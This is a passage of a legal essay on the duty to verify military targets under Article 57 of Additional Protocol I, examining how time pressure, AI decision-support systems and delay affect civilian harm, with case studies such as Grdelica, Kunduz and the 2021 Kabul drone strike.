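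The duty to verify falls on those who plan or decide upon an attack. They must make the effort, but the law does not require them to be right every time. A committee that reviewed NATO's 1999 bombing of Yugoslavia for the prosecutor of the UN war crimes tribunal for the former Yugoslavia (ICTY) called the duty "high but not absolute". A commander must set up an effective system for collecting and evaluating information about targets, and must direct the forces to use their available technical means to identify targets. Quéguiner adds that a state need not own the latest reconnaissance equipment, but that someone must update the information before the attack if time has passed since the planning.

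The choice of means and methods includes the time and direction of an attack as well as the weapon. In 1991, pilots over Iraq were advised to attack city bridges lengthwise, so that a bomb released too early or too late would fall in the river and not on houses. Most lawyers leave the choice of weapon to the commander, but Quéguiner argues that a force must use its precision weapons wherever practically possible, though it has no duty to buy them.

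The duty to cancel or suspend applies to everyone involved, including the crew. Quéguiner gives two examples from the Kosovo campaign. On 14 April 1999, NATO planners who had already attacked a convoy began to doubt that it was military. They suspended the operation for more than 20 minutes, sent a slower aircraft to look, and called off further attacks when they learned that the convoy included civilian vehicles. In the other case, a pilot who had already launched a weapon at a radar noticed a church nearby and steered the weapon into the woods.

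Because the article provides for suspension as well as cancellation, delaying an ordered attack is lawful and sometimes obligatory. Quéguiner, drawing on an Australian military manual, describes a crew with orders to destroy a command post who see a red cross or a similar emblem on it. They must suspend the attack, report what they have seen and ask for confirmation. If they receive no information showing that the target is military, the law requires them to keep the attack suspended.

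### What "feasible" means

The US Department of Defense revised the relevant passages of its Law of War Manual in July 2023. *The Department of Defense Updates the Law of War Manual* (2024), a journal note, reproduces them at length. The department defines feasible precautions in the usual way, as those that are "practicable or practically possible", taking into account all the circumstances at the time, both humanitarian and military. It adds that much depends on what time permits.

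The checks the department gives as examples take very different amounts of time. Comparing a location with the no-strike list may take seconds. Identifying a target visually from a drone takes longer, and reviewing previously approved targets "at reasonable intervals" is an ongoing task. An attacker can also provoke a reaction that helps identify a target, for instance by ordering a ship to stop.

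According to the manual, none of this prevents commanders from acting "at the speed of relevance", provided they assess the available information in good faith. Caroline Krass, then the Defense Department's general counsel, repeated the phrase when she announced the revision in *Department of Defense Issues Update to DoD Law of War Manual* (2023), published by the Lieber Institute, a law-of-war center at the US military academy at West Point. The phrase could mean that a quick decision can be lawful, which few would dispute, or that the pace of the war determines how much checking a commander must do. The first reading fits the manual better, because the same passage keeps the duty to take feasible precautions.

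The manual's omission of the word "all" may matter more, because Article 57 requires "all" feasible precautions. Two members of Congress, Sara Jacobs and Richard Durbin, told Krass that this dangerously lowers the standard. A commander who has time both to consult the no-strike list and to wait for a second drone, but only consults the list, breaches the Protocol. The commander could at least argue that one precaution was enough under the American wording.

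### The argument from urgency

The case for leaving out a check when time is short runs as follows:

1. An attacker owes only those precautions that are feasible.
2. A check whose result would arrive after the decision window has closed is not feasible.
3. Therefore, an attacker who omits such a check does nothing unlawful by omitting it.

The argument is a valid excuse for the missing check, but people often wrongly take it to show that the strike was lawful. A strike can still break other rules.

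The law requires attackers to do only what is feasible when they verify targets and choose means of attack. Feasibility does not limit the ban on excessive civilian harm or the duty to cancel or suspend an attack. A commander who had no time for a formal collateral damage estimate has an excuse for not having one, but the missing estimate does not excuse attacking a target beside a crowded market that the commander could see.

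When there is no time for a full check, a shorter version may still be feasible. A legal adviser who needs five minutes to review a file might be able to answer one question in one minute. The attacker must do everything feasible, so if a full check would take too long, the attacker must still do the shorter version and all the other checks that time allows. Quéguiner accepts that "emerging targets", which appear suddenly and leave no time for complicated procedures, call for a faster analysis against criteria set beforehand, but he insists that this faster procedure must leave room for practical precautions.

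Whether a check is feasible also depends on when feasibility is judged. An officer who waits too long to start a check can truthfully say that it is no longer feasible, even though it was feasible when the window opened. If feasibility were judged only at the last moment, any delay in starting a check would help excuse the failure to do it.

### Whether urgency lowers the certainty required

In the earlier example of the vehicle approaching a town, suppose the second drone cannot arrive in time and the crew thinks the passengers are probably fighters. The shortage of time clearly limits how the crew can find out more. Whether it also lets them act on less certainty is disputed.

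Quéguiner says an attack may begin only once the commander is convinced, on all the information at hand, that the target is military. If there is doubt, the attacker must get more information, and bombing on suspicion alone is itself a violation. He finds reported US strikes on Iraqi leaders in 2003 hard to reconcile with the law, because American forces were fairly sure that some high-ranking figure was in a building but did not firmly know who.

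The US manual has no fixed standard of proof. What is reasonable depends on the time and resources available, the risk to civilians if the decision is wrong, the risk to friendly forces, and the expected military advantage. Schmitt and Schauss also reject a single threshold. They argue that armed forces have always attacked some targets despite doubt, so the law cannot require certainty. Some level of doubt is too high, but the Protocol does not specify what level.

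A crude model shows where pure balancing would lead. Let *p* be the probability that the target is genuine, *A* the harm that an immediate strike on a genuine target would prevent, and *H* the harm that a mistaken strike would cause. Striking does more good than harm on average if

*p* × *A* > (1 − *p*) × *H*, which means *p* > *H* ÷ (*A* + *H*).

If a mistaken strike would kill 10 people and a missile launcher left alone would kill 30, the threshold of certainty for striking is 10 ÷ (10 + 30), or 25 percent. If the launcher left alone would kill only 2, because another chance to hit it will come in an hour, the threshold rises to 10 ÷ (10 + 2), or 83 percent. Time isn't in the formula, so a short window matters only because of what the attacker would lose by waiting. Having only five minutes is not by itself a reason to accept more doubt.

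An attacker who is only 25 percent sure that a target is genuine believes it probably is not. The US manual requires the decision-maker to have "an honest and genuine belief" that the target is military, and speculation is not enough. The department gives the example of a man of military age about whom nothing else is known. Any balancing therefore has to take place above that minimum. By this standard, the 20-second checks that officers described in Gaza, which established only that a person was male, could not have justified an attack on their own. The justification would have depended on the quality of the evidence behind Lavender's mark.

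### A tempo of the attacker's own choosing

Article 57 has no specific rule on urgency that the attacker created. An attacker can reasonably argue that such urgency should count when judging which precautions were feasible. Feasibility takes military considerations into account, and these can include tempo. For example, a surprise attack on air defenses may work only if many strikes land at once. The officer at the console may also have only two minutes, regardless of who caused the time pressure.

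If any tempo a force chose counted as time pressure, a headquarters could avoid most of its duty to verify targets by setting a quota. This would give the best excuse for not checking to the side most able to slow down.

Each person should answer for the time they controlled. An officer who receives a case with two minutes left should answer for how they used those two minutes. The planner who scheduled the strike should answer for whether more time was practicable, since Article 57 addresses planners directly and the duty of constant care begins before the attack. The ICTY committee's requirement of an effective intelligence system also supports holding planners responsible, because nobody can build such a system once the decision window has opened. If the aircraft over the house on the Euphrates could have circled, the targeting officer's lack of time does not excuse the command that could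 have ordered the aircraft to wait.

If a state has no duty to buy the best sensors, it presumably has no duty to hire an unlimited number of reviewers, but removing reviewers it already has is harder to defend. Under Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth, the Pentagon cut the staff who work on preventing and investigating civilian casualties by about 90 percent, according to RecentlyHeard's *A Tragedy In Iran Might Persuade Hegseth To Change Course*. The Pentagon's inspector general found that the cuts may have violated laws meant to protect noncombatants. Human Rights Watch's *US Defense Secretary's Media Remarks on Rules of Engagement* (2026) describes a deliberate weakening of protections, including the removal of senior military lawyers. None of this proves that any particular strike went unchecked, but a command that dismissed its reviewers has a weaker claim that it lacked time for review.

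A faster tempo has also become an explicit aim. In April 2026 the Pentagon approved an unpublished revision of its targeting manual, which Bloomberg reviewed. According to NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, the revision includes a prediction that AI will shorten the time from sensor to shooter and "increase the tempo of operations". It also cites the speed of future warfare and adversaries' development of AI. A commander can cite the pace as a circumstance to the extent that the enemy forces it, but if it is also a goal of US doctrine, the planners who adopted that goal share responsibility for the checks it leaves no time for.

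### When doubt remains

When in doubt, an attacker must treat a person as a civilian and presume that a house, school or place of worship is not in military use, under Articles 50(1) and 52(3) of the Protocol. In 2015 the Department of Defense denied that customary law contained any such presumption, but in 2023 it called the presumption a legal duty. Dunlap (2023) argues in *DoD's law of war about-face is problematic for both civilians and warfighters* that the change could endanger both groups. Other critics fear that it will make US forces too cautious.

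The department still treats the presumption as a starting point, and US commanders may attack despite "some doubt" if they have acted in good faith, taken feasible precautions and met their other duties to reduce the risk to civilians. If a missing check leaves the commander without a genuine belief that the target is military, the commander must drop the strike under either text. If the commander believes the target is military but has some remaining doubt, the Protocol's wording suggests dropping the strike, while the manual may permit it. Schmitt and Schauss read the Protocol as tolerating some doubt too, which would narrow the gap.

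Crews may also struggle to judge whether an attack would cause excessive harm, because they may not know what it is meant to achieve. Some commentators therefore argue that crews in a coordinated operation should leave that judgment to the planners. If the plan is to destroy every bridge over a river to stop an army, one bridge may look worthless to the pilot assigned to it, even though the whole plan is justified. Crews who paused to debate this could disrupt the attack.

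Quéguiner finds this logical but misleading. If a tank driver sees that fleeing civilians are sheltering under the bridge, he cannot assume that the planners took them into account. He must at least suspend the attack so that they can leave, or ask for confirmation in light of what he has seen. This seems right, and it gives a usable rule for when to query an order. Although the planners know more about the attack's purpose, the driver has newer information about who is there.

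### The bridge at Grdelica

At about 11:40 a.m. on 12 April 1999, a NATO aircraft attacked a railway bridge over the Grdelica gorge in Serbia. NATO said the bridge was on a supply route for Serb forces in Kosovo. A five-carriage passenger train was crossing, and the first bomb cut one of its carriages in half. The crew then aimed a second bomb at the other end of the bridge, but the train had slid forward and this bomb hit it too. The ICTY committee counted at least 10 dead. Amnesty International's *"Collateral Damage" or Unlawful Killings?* (2000) reports at least 12.

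General Wesley Clark, NATO's supreme commander in Europe, said the pilot noticed the train less than a second before impact, too late to divert the bomb. NATO showed the cockpit video to support this. A German newspaper later reported that the video had run at three times its real speed. NATO's spokesman told Amnesty that analysts had sped up their tapes because they had so much footage to get through. Ekkehard Wenz, a German who wrote a technical report on the incident, concluded that the crew had considerably longer than NATO claimed. The committee replied that even by his estimate, the crew probably had less than 7 or 8 seconds, while flying a fast aircraft and performing several tasks.

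Seven seconds is too short to consult anyone. It might be enough to steer a bomb away, as the pilot near the church did, but only if the person controlling it notices the train at once. The better criticism of the first bomb is Amnesty's argument that, before its release, the same aircraft or another one could have flown over the area to see whether a train was coming, and waited for it to pass. That might have exposed a crew to air defenses, and a train could still have appeared afterward. But the bridge was a fixed target, and the crew had only seconds because they had already released the bomb.

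The argument from urgency does not apply to the second bomb. The crew knew about the train and had to circle back, and nothing in Clark's account suggests that the bridge had to be destroyed within those minutes. They could have suspended the attack or asked for instructions. Clark said the pilot "believed he still had to accomplish his mission" and aimed at the end away from the train. Clark called the bridge relatively long, but the estimate in the committee's report is 50 meters, which is shorter than a typical five-carriage train. Smoke and clouds then hid the bridge, another reason for doubt. Amnesty concludes that the second attack appears to have violated the duty to cancel or suspend an attack, unless destroying the bridge at that moment was important enough to justify the likely deaths, which NATO has not argued.

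The committee found that the bridge was a legitimate target and that the crew had not deliberately attacked the train. It saw no sufficient basis for investigating the first bomb. Its members disagreed about whether the crew had been reckless with the second, but agreed that the tribunal should not investigate the incident. They also found no grounds for investigating anyone higher in the chain of command.

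This was a decision about criminal prosecution. The crime of unlawful attack requires intent or recklessness, not just simple negligence. A state can breach Article 57 through carelessness even if no individual has committed a crime. The news organization IWPR reported that Carla Del Ponte, the tribunal's prosecutor, said in answer to Amnesty that her office, unlike Amnesty, needed evidence that would stand up in court beyond reasonable doubt. That distinction is fair, but the committee was deciding whether to start collecting evidence, and a disagreement about recklessness looks like a reason to collect more.

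The committee also argued that precautions that work in a very high percentage of cases are not necessarily inadequate because of a few failures. NATO flew 10,484 strike sorties in the campaign and killed about 500 civilians. The committee's reasoning is sound as a test of NATO's procedures as a whole, but it has no bearing on whether this crew should have held back the second bomb.

### What the commander knew

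Investigators are supposed to judge a decision by what a reasonable commander would have concluded from the information available at the time. Under the US manual, the commander must also have acted in good faith. If the four men at the house on the Euphrates turned out to be fishermen, that alone would not make the strike unlawful. But an officer who bombs a house on a hunch has broken the rule even if the house turns out to be a command post.

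The standard leaves room for disagreement. The ICTY committee applied it to weighing civilian harm against military advantage, and accepted that a human rights lawyer and an experienced combat commander would probably weigh the two differently. Commanders from different armed forces might also disagree in close cases, but the committee expected them to agree in many others that the harm was clearly disproportionate.

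It is also hard to say what a commander "knew" when the information is spread across a large organization. In the first hours of the 2026 war with Iran, a US strike on the school in Minab killed almost 170 people, most of them children. Iran's military had once occupied the building. Defense officials quoted by RecentlyHeard said the government had intelligence that it had been converted into a school, but this never reached the planners. Given the information they had, the planners may have acted reasonably. Quéguiner argues that responsibility exists at every link in the chain, so the intelligence services are responsible for unreliable information and the planners for incompetence, negligence or bad faith in using it. Lack of time is a poor excuse here too, because the attackers chose when to start the war and someone could have checked beforehand whether the building was still in military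 use.

### Decision-support systems and the standard of care

Software can change what a commander may reasonably be expected to know. The Lieber Institute's *Fighting at Machine Speed* (2026) applies this idea to counterfire, or attacks on the enemy's artillery. Its author, Megan Ezekannagha, is a law student and an artillery officer in the Texas Army National Guard. She discusses Maven, TITAN and ASTARTE, US systems that collect and sort data faster than people can.

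Ezekannagha distinguishes reactive counterfire, which answers guns that have just fired, from proactive counterfire, which seeks them out before they fire. She says the law allows reduced precautions in a reactive mission as long as commanders judge in good faith, but requires more in a proactive one because they may have time to study patterns of activity, validate the target and consider collateral harm. She also argues that using AI can itself be a feasible precaution. Once an army has fielded a system that reduces uncertainty, a commander who never learned to use it may fail the duty to assess the available information in good faith.

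If she is right, urgency becomes a somewhat weaker reason for skipping checks as software improves. When a program can compare a location with the no-strike list in under a second, there is no excuse for omitting the comparison. However, Ezekannagha assumes that armies use these systems properly, and her recommendations for doing so are demanding. Units would have to check the data regularly, name people responsible for it, train staff to spot flawed inputs, and control who can change the no-strike list or the settings for estimating civilian harm. Operators would also need to be able to edit the fire commands that the software proposes. If they can't, she argues, the system is in effect making the legal judgment even though a person formally approves the strike.

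Counterfire is also an easier case, because enemy artillery is plainly military and the remaining questions are whether the gun is still there and who is near it. Dorsey and Bo (2025), in *AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems in the Joint Targeting Cycle*, examine a harder case, Israel's reported use of AI decision-support systems since October 2023. They argue that software supposedly meant only to assist people has become part of identifying, selecting and nominating targets, and that this can constrain or even exclude meaningful human involvement in decisions with legal consequences. They attribute the danger to cognitive bias, system errors and speed, and want regulators to look beyond autonomous weapons.

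The two accounts are compatible because Dorsey and Bo rely on reports about Israeli practice, some of which the IDF disputes, while Ezekannagha mainly describes how well-run units ought to work. But they have different implications for a commander who pleads lack of time. On Ezekannagha's account, good software makes more precautions feasible, so the commander is obliged to take more of them. Dorsey and Bo worry that the same software can raise the pace until a reviewer has no real opportunity to disagree with it. A command that sets such a pace has itself created the shortage of time, and should have to show that a slower pace was impracticable.

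## What delay gains and what it costs

Even when a command could delay a strike, it may be right to go ahead. A missile launcher may drive off and fire from somewhere else, and soldiers under attack may die while headquarters waits for better information. Whether a delay is worth these risks depends partly on what it is meant to change.

### Four ways to hold back

An attacker who wants to learn more can delay the strike and keep observing the target. CNA's *Protecting Civilians in Gaza* (2023) lists "tactical patience" among the precautions available to the Israeli military, along with surveillance to detect civilians entering the target area. The extra time helps only if it brings evidence the staff did not already have.

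Postponing a strike can also reduce the number of people nearby, even if the attacker learns nothing new about the target. If a depot is certainly military but stands beside a market, the attacker can strike at night, when the stalls are empty. But if the attacker misjudges local habits, more people may be nearby at the later time.

An interim act, such as a low pass by an aircraft, is meant to change how people at the target behave. Human Rights Watch's *Troops in Contact* (2008), a study of airstrikes in Afghanistan, describes a scale of force that starts with flyovers intended to deter and ends with bombs. A noisy jet may scatter bystanders, and their reaction may help show who they are, but any fighters there will also learn that an aircraft has found them.

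A crew can also sometimes abort after release, by steering the weapon away while it is in flight.

Each kind of delay suits different mistakes. *Mistakes in War* (2024), a legal study, separates five kinds of error in US counterterrorism strikes, which match the kinds of delay roughly as follows:

| Mistake | Delay most likely to help |
|---|---|
| The attacker misidentifies the target | Waiting to learn more |
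| The attacker fails to detect civilians who are present | Waiting to learn more, or a warning pass |
| The strike sets off a second explosion, for example of stored ammunition | Postponing until the surroundings are empty |
| A civilian enters the area after release | Diverting the weapon |
| The attacker misjudges whether the expected harm is excessive | None, unless someone uses the time to reconsider |

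CNA (2018) attributes about half of the civilian casualties that US forces caused in Afghanistan to misidentification. Girls cutting grass with sickles, for instance, looked like armed men. Identifying every target correctly would not have prevented the other half.

### A rule for waiting

A simple comparison captures most of the choice. Wait if

fall in the chance of error × harm of an error > chance of losing the target × cost of losing it.

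Suppose a crew is following a vehicle and thinks there is a 10 percent chance that it is the wrong one. Watching for five more minutes would cut the chance of a mistaken strike to 4 percent, but there is a 20 percent chance that the vehicle would get away in that time. On a common scale, a mistaken strike has a harm of 10 and losing the vehicle has a harm of 2. These numbers are invented.

| Situation | Gain from waiting | Cost of waiting | Better choice |
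|---|---|---|---|
| The vehicle is not about to attack | 0.06 × 10 = 0.6 | 0.20 × 2 = 0.4 | Wait |
| It is about to attack, so losing it costs 8 | 0.06 × 10 = 0.6 | 0.20 × 8 = 1.6 | Do not wait |
| It is about to attack, but the troops at risk pull back, which cuts the chance of a successful attack to 5 percent | 0.06 × 10 = 0.6 | 0.05 × 8 = 0.4 | Wait |
| It is not about to attack, but the camera angle is poor and error falls only to 9 percent | 0.01 × 10 = 0.1 | 0.20 × 2 = 0.4 | Do not wait |

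Crews can repeat the comparison after each look. They usually learn less from later looks than from the first, so further watching eventually stops being worthwhile. The rule compares only striking now with striking later, so "do not wait" can also mean letting the vehicle go.

The rule slightly undervalues waiting. Take 100 such vehicles, none of them about to attack, of which 10 are the wrong ones. Striking them all immediately means 10 mistaken strikes at 10 units of harm each, or 100 units. If the crews wait, 20 vehicles get away, but about 2 of those were never targets, so the loss is 18 real targets at 2 units each, or 36. Watching would fail to catch 4 of the mistakes, but about 0.8 of those vehicles would also have left, so 3.2 mistaken strikes remain, or 32 units. Waiting therefore does 68 units of harm, compared with the 80 given by the simple rule.

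This calculation is a decision aid, not the legal test. Whatever the result, the attacker must still genuinely believe that the target is military, and the duty to suspend an attack still applies.

The weights are also judgments, and a small change in them can reverse the answer. In the first row, waiting is no longer worthwhile once the weight given to losing the vehicle exceeds 3. Someone who describes a target as about to attack may therefore settle whether to wait without providing better information about who is inside.

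### Whether planned strikes make fewer mistakes

If having time to check a target prevents mistakes, planned strikes should harm civilians less often than fast ones. For its 2008 study, Human Rights Watch built a database of every reported airstrike in Afghanistan from November 2005 to July 2008. It took bomb counts from the US Air Force's daily summaries and death counts from several sources, including the UN, hospitals, the press and an office that monitored security for aid groups. It also interviewed witnesses and officials.

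| Period | Airstrikes that killed civilians | Civilians killed | Planned strikes among them |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2006 | 13 | 116 | Possibly 1 |
| 2007 | 22 | 321 | Possibly 1 |
| January to July 2008 | 12 | 119 | None |

Both planned cases are doubtful. Human Rights Watch's chapter *Airstrikes* notes that the 2007 attack, which killed seven people at a religious school, may have been a rocket strike. The 2006 attack killed four people in a house and may not have been planned. If both count, planned strikes account for 11 of the 556 deaths, or about 2 percent. NATO and US Central Command disputed the overall figures, according to AIN's *Report Scores Civilian Deaths, Shortcomings in U.S./NATO Afghan Air Ops* (2008).

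The table doesn't give the total number of planned strikes, so it can't show how likely each one was to kill civilians. Two of the 47 deadly strikes were planned, or about 4 percent. If only 4 percent of all strikes were planned, planned and unplanned strikes were equally likely to kill civilians. The planned share of all strikes was probably higher, but dynamic targeting dominated these wars. Huntley (2022) writes in *Airstrikes, Civilian Casualties, and the Role of JAGs in the Targeting Process* that the vast majority of US targeting over the previous 20 years was dynamic.

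Still, the checks available in each case could plausibly explain the difference. Before a planned strike, US and NATO staffs watched the site for hours or days to learn who came and went, and made a formal estimate of civilian harm. When ground troops under fire called for help, one of the few checks left was a quick estimate by the controller directing the aircraft, who might also be under fire. NATO lawyers told Human Rights Watch that in some of these cases, forces did not know who was in the area they bombed.

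Huntley, who advised US strike cells as a Navy lawyer between 2006 and 2016, reports that reviews of civilian harm agree that mistakes are more likely in dynamic and self-defense strikes than in deliberate ones. He considers the comparison unfair because deliberate targets are often plainly military, such as a base or a tank, while a dynamic target may be a civilian house that the enemy is using. Planners of deliberate strikes can also usually choose from more weapons, whereas a strike cell has to use what is nearby. Giving the strike cell another hour would not remove all of these differences.

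A second comparison comes from Afghanistan, where NATO and the United States announced in July 2007 that they would use smaller munitions, delay attacks that might harm civilians, and leave house searches to the Afghan army. Airstrikes had killed about 39 civilians a month until then. The rate fell to about 10 for the rest of the year, although forces dropped more bombs. But the fighting had also moved to thinly populated mountains, and delay was only one of several changes. In the first seven months of 2008 the rate rose to 17, so Human Rights Watch doubts that the changes made a systematic difference. That conclusion may be a little harsh, because the use of airpower had surged by then and the rate was still less than half the early 2007 rate.

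RAND, a research organization that does much of its work for the Pentagon, studied the 2017 battle to retake the Syrian city of Raqqa from the Islamic State, interviewing more than 80 people and reading thousands of pages of reports and strike logs. *Civilian Casualties*, an article carried by the Syrian activist group Raqqa Is Being Slaughtered Silently, reports that RAND found most of the airstrikes were dynamic and left little time to reduce the risk to civilians. But RAND also blamed decisions that delaying a single strike could not have undone. Military Times' *Pentagon policies don't do enough to prevent harm to civilians* (2022) reports that the coalition had encircled the city, which trapped its residents, and that its reliance on airpower made it hard to learn where they were sheltering.

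Civilian casualties are also hard to count. McNerney, Tarini and colleagues reviewed the Pentagon's methods in *U.S. Department of Defense Civilian Casualty Policies and Procedures* (2022), using more than 80 interviews and a random sample from over 3,000 assessments and related records. They conclude that civilian harm is inherently hard to detect in air campaigns. For Raqqa, the coalition accepted responsibility for 240 people killed or wounded, while a group of Syrian and international organizations estimated between 774 and 1,600. Airwars' *Death in the City* (2018) notes that the coalition dismissed far more reports as "non-credible" than it accepted.

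Underreporting could also make planned strikes look safer than they were. RAND's *Trying to Forestall the Next Civilian Casualty Horror* (2022) points out that a staff that judged the risk low beforehand has little reason to search for victims afterward. Planned strikes are the most likely to have a formal low estimate. Such underreporting affects military counts more than the Human Rights Watch figures, which came mostly from outside the armed forces.

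A 2018 Pentagon review found that letting lower-ranking officers approve strikes was not a major factor in the increase in civilian casualties in Iraq and Syria, according to the Soufan Center's *Civilian Casualties and the Struggle for Transparency*. If that is right, a fast strike is dangerous mainly because of what the approving officer doesn't know, and sending the case to a general adds little unless the general knows more.

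Planned strikes probably harm civilians by mistake less often than dynamic ones, but nobody has shown how much of the difference comes from having more time. A better study would compare dynamic strikes on similar targets in similar places, some made after ten minutes of watching and others after an hour.

### Kunduz, 2009

On the night of 3 September 2009, Taliban fighters seized two fuel tankers, which then got stuck on a sandbank in the Kunduz River in northern Afghanistan. Colonel Georg Klein, who commanded the nearby German base, feared that the insurgents would use the tankers as bombs against his troops. An informant said by phone that only insurgents were present. Aerial video showed many people around the trucks but could not show who they were, and many were villagers collecting fuel.

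According to published accounts of the radio traffic, the crews of two US F-15 jets proposed a low pass to scatter the crowd. The German side refused and told the crews the threat was imminent. The jets dropped two bombs. Estimates of the dead run as high as 142, and Germany later paid the families of about 90 victims. German federal prosecutors closed their case against Klein in 2010, accepting that he had believed only insurgents were there.

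*Know Your Enemy* (Marchant 2019), a doctoral thesis on the intelligence that attackers need, treats Kunduz as a case of insufficient knowledge. A low pass might have supplied some of that knowledge, because villagers would probably have run. It would also have warned any insurgents there. The tankers could not move, so the warning would have mattered very little if Klein wanted to hit only them. If he also wanted to hit the men around them, he could have lost most of the target. In his own report on the strike, he wrote of destroying the insurgents along with the trucks.

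The crews made a good suggestion, but Klein was the person least likely to accept it. He believed there were no civilians to warn, so he saw only a disadvantage in the pass. He would probably have given an AI system the same answer if it had made the same counterproposal. A factual question might have done more. The German side had reported "troops in contact", the phrase for ground forces in a fight, when no NATO troops were fighting at the river. Software with access to the positions of friendly units could have detected this within seconds, but it would then have needed a rule for sending the discrepancy to someone other than Klein.

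### Kabul, 2021

On 29 August 2021, during the US withdrawal from Afghanistan, American drones followed a white Toyota through Kabul for about eight hours. Three days earlier, a suicide bomber had killed 13 US service members and about 170 Afghans at the airport, and analysts believed the driver was preparing another attack. The driver, Zemari Ahmadi, worked for a US aid group, and the containers he loaded held water. The drone strike killed 10 civilians, including seven children, ABC 17 News reports.

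The staff watched for hours to learn more. They also delayed firing until the car was stationary, partly to reduce the risk to civilians, according to General Kenneth McKenzie, then head of US Central Command. The car had stopped in the courtyard of a family home, where children came out to meet it.

Eight hours of watching did not correct the error because almost everything Ahmadi did fitted both explanations. A man planning an attack might carry heavy containers and visit several addresses, and so might an aid worker running errands. An observation helps distinguish two explanations only if it is more likely under one than the other. Very little of the staff's video provided such evidence, so waiting hardly reduced the chance of error.

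Marguiles (2023), in *Benchmarks for Reducing Civilian Harm in Armed Conflict*, describes confirmation bias as the tendency to read even neutral or contrary evidence as support for what one already thinks. Lieutenant General Sami Said, who reviewed the Kabul strike for the Air Force, named confirmation bias and communication failures as causes. He found no violation of the law of war. He also said that a child was visible in the video two minutes before launch, but only to someone looking for one.

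Kabul was not unusual in this respect. In PBS's *How negligence, systemic issues lead to civilian casualties from U.S. airstrikes*, the analyst Larry Lewis describes a 2010 strike in Afghanistan. US special forces knew that enemy fighters were in a certain direction, and their drone operators picked out the nearest thing in that direction, which was three vehicles. They followed the vehicles and then struck them, killing dozens of civilians.

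An AI system that responded to a doubtful order by waiting a fixed time would have achieved nothing in Kabul. Software that labeled each new stop "suspicious" would have made the error harder to see. A more useful system would identify at the start what the staff would expect to observe if the driver were harmless, and then look for it. It might have proposed finding out who owned the buildings he visited. It would also need neutral wording, since CNA warns that leading language can trigger bias. For example, it would report "two adults and one smaller figure near the car" rather than "target meets associates," which assumes the driver is a target.

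There was a good reason to act quickly, because if the car had held explosives, waiting another hour could have allowed an attack that killed as many people as the airport bombing. But that danger did not make the evidence any stronger.

### Tarnak Farm, 2002

On the night of 17 April 2002, two US F-16 pilots saw gunfire on the ground near Kandahar, Afghanistan. It came from Canadian soldiers practicing with live ammunition at the Tarnak Farm range. Nobody had told the pilots about the exercise. One of them, Major Harry Schmidt, asked for permission to fire his cannon. The controllers told him to stand by, then to hold fire. Within seconds he said he was attacking in self-defense, and he dropped a laser-guided bomb that killed four Canadians and wounded eight.

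The order to hold fire was right, and it gave time to find out who was on the ground. It failed because the rules let a pilot override it when he judged that he or his wingman was under attack. Pilots need this exception because a controller on another aircraft may not see a missile coming, but it also meant that a pilot ordered to wait could decide for himself to fire.

The Air Force found Schmidt guilty of dereliction of duty in 2004, fined him and reprimanded him. He said in his defense that he believed the gunfire threatened his fellow pilot. Even given that belief, the two jets could have flown out of range and waited there for an answer at little risk.

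The case for overriding a hold is much weaker for an uncrewed aircraft. If the drone waits and the threat is real, the loss may be one machine, so the right-hand side of the waiting rule is small. A command could program such an aircraft to leave and report instead of firing to protect itself. The decision is harder when the aircraft is protecting people on the ground, because they may die if it wrongly holds fire. Air defense crews under hold-fire orders face the same problem with far less time.

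### How a claim of imminent threat removes delay

All three strikes rested on a claim of imminent danger. Such danger makes waiting riskier, and claiming it can move approval from a general to the senior person on the ground. According to Huntley, a US self-defense strike also often needs no formal collateral damage estimate.

Whether forces delay a defensive strike to check the target depends largely on what they count as an "imminent" threat. In 2008, according to Human Rights Watch, NATO let its forces in Afghanistan use airstrikes defensively against "manifest and overwhelming force". The US rule required only "the threat of the imminent use of force", and a senior US general added that imminent did not have to mean instantaneous. A top commander defended the broader wording because it gave officers on the ground flexibility. That wording also made it easier to treat a possible attack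 later in the day as a reason not to check now.

Marguiles writes that certain US units relied too heavily on claims of self-defense, and so avoided limits set by senior commanders and civilian officials. The New York Times made the more serious accusation that some personnel deliberately mislabeled strikes to get around the process, which Huntley calls troubling. Huntley warns against automatic suspicion, since US teams that accompany local forces into battle will come under fire more often. But from his own experience, he doubts that a car driving miles from friendly troops could justify a self-defense strike without further intelligence, such as an intercepted conversation about an attack or tracking that showed the car came from a known bomb factory.

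A strike at Nijrab, north of Kabul, shows how a claim of danger can persist after the danger has passed. In March 2007 insurgents fired a rocket at a US outpost and missed. Pilots saw two armed men leave the scene and enter a compound. The outpost fired mortars for an hour, and then an aircraft dropped two 2,000-pound bombs on the main house, killing nine civilians. No US ground troops were in contact with the enemy at that point. A relative of the victims said that Americans had searched the house the day before and seen women and children there. An hour would have been long enough to ask the soldiers who had searched the house.

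An AI system cannot tell from a declaration alone whether a threat is real, but it could ask who is in danger, from what, and how soon, and compare the answers with the positions of friendly troops. If the danger is said to be an hour away, most of that hour is available for checking. A declaration of imminent threat could also expire after a few minutes unless someone renewed it with fresh evidence. Soldiers under direct fire should not have to answer questions before help arrives, so the system would need to let their requests through and question only threats that nobody has yet acted on.

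### Diverting a weapon in flight

A laser-guided bomb follows a spot of laser light that someone holds on the target, so a crew can divert the bomb as it falls by moving the spot to an empty field. Many satellite-guided bombs fly to coordinates that the crew loaded before release and cannot accept new ones, though some newer weapons can receive them by radio.

A crew has less time to divert a bomb than the bomb spends falling. Suppose it falls for 30 seconds and needs the last 8 to reach a safe spot off to one side, and the crew needs 5 seconds to notice a problem, decide and move the laser. It is then too late to divert the bomb for anyone the crew first sees in the last 13 seconds. In that time, a child running at 3 meters a second covers 39 meters and a car at 10 meters a second covers 130, so someone has to watch well beyond the area that the bomb will damage.

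To divert a bomb after release, the crew also needs an empty place within the bomb's reach, which it should choose before release. A dense city may have no such place. Cloud or smoke can hide the laser spot, and a late correction may bring the bomb down somewhere between the target and the empty place. Diversion does little to prevent strikes on misidentified targets, because a crew that has wrongly trusted its evidence for eight hours is unlikely to change its mind in the last 20 seconds.

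Software that monitored the video for movement might cut the noticing time to one second. If it then moved the laser by itself, the dead time would fall from 13 seconds to about 9, because the bomb would still need 8. If a person had to approve the move first and took 4 seconds to answer, the dead time would return to 13 seconds.

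## When a legal adviser can be consulted

There is often enough time to consult a legal adviser before a bomb is released, but not while it is falling. The law of war does not require a commander to consult one about any particular strike.

### Article 82

Article 82 of Additional Protocol I requires states to ensure that legal advisers are available, "when necessary", to advise commanders "at the appropriate level" on how to apply the Geneva Conventions and the Protocol, and on what to teach troops about these rules. The duty also applies in peacetime, so states can't wait for a war to train their advisers.

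The article doesn't define "necessary" or specify which levels of command need a legal adviser. It requires advisers to be available, but it doesn't require commanders to consult them or follow their advice. It also sets no time limit for giving advice.

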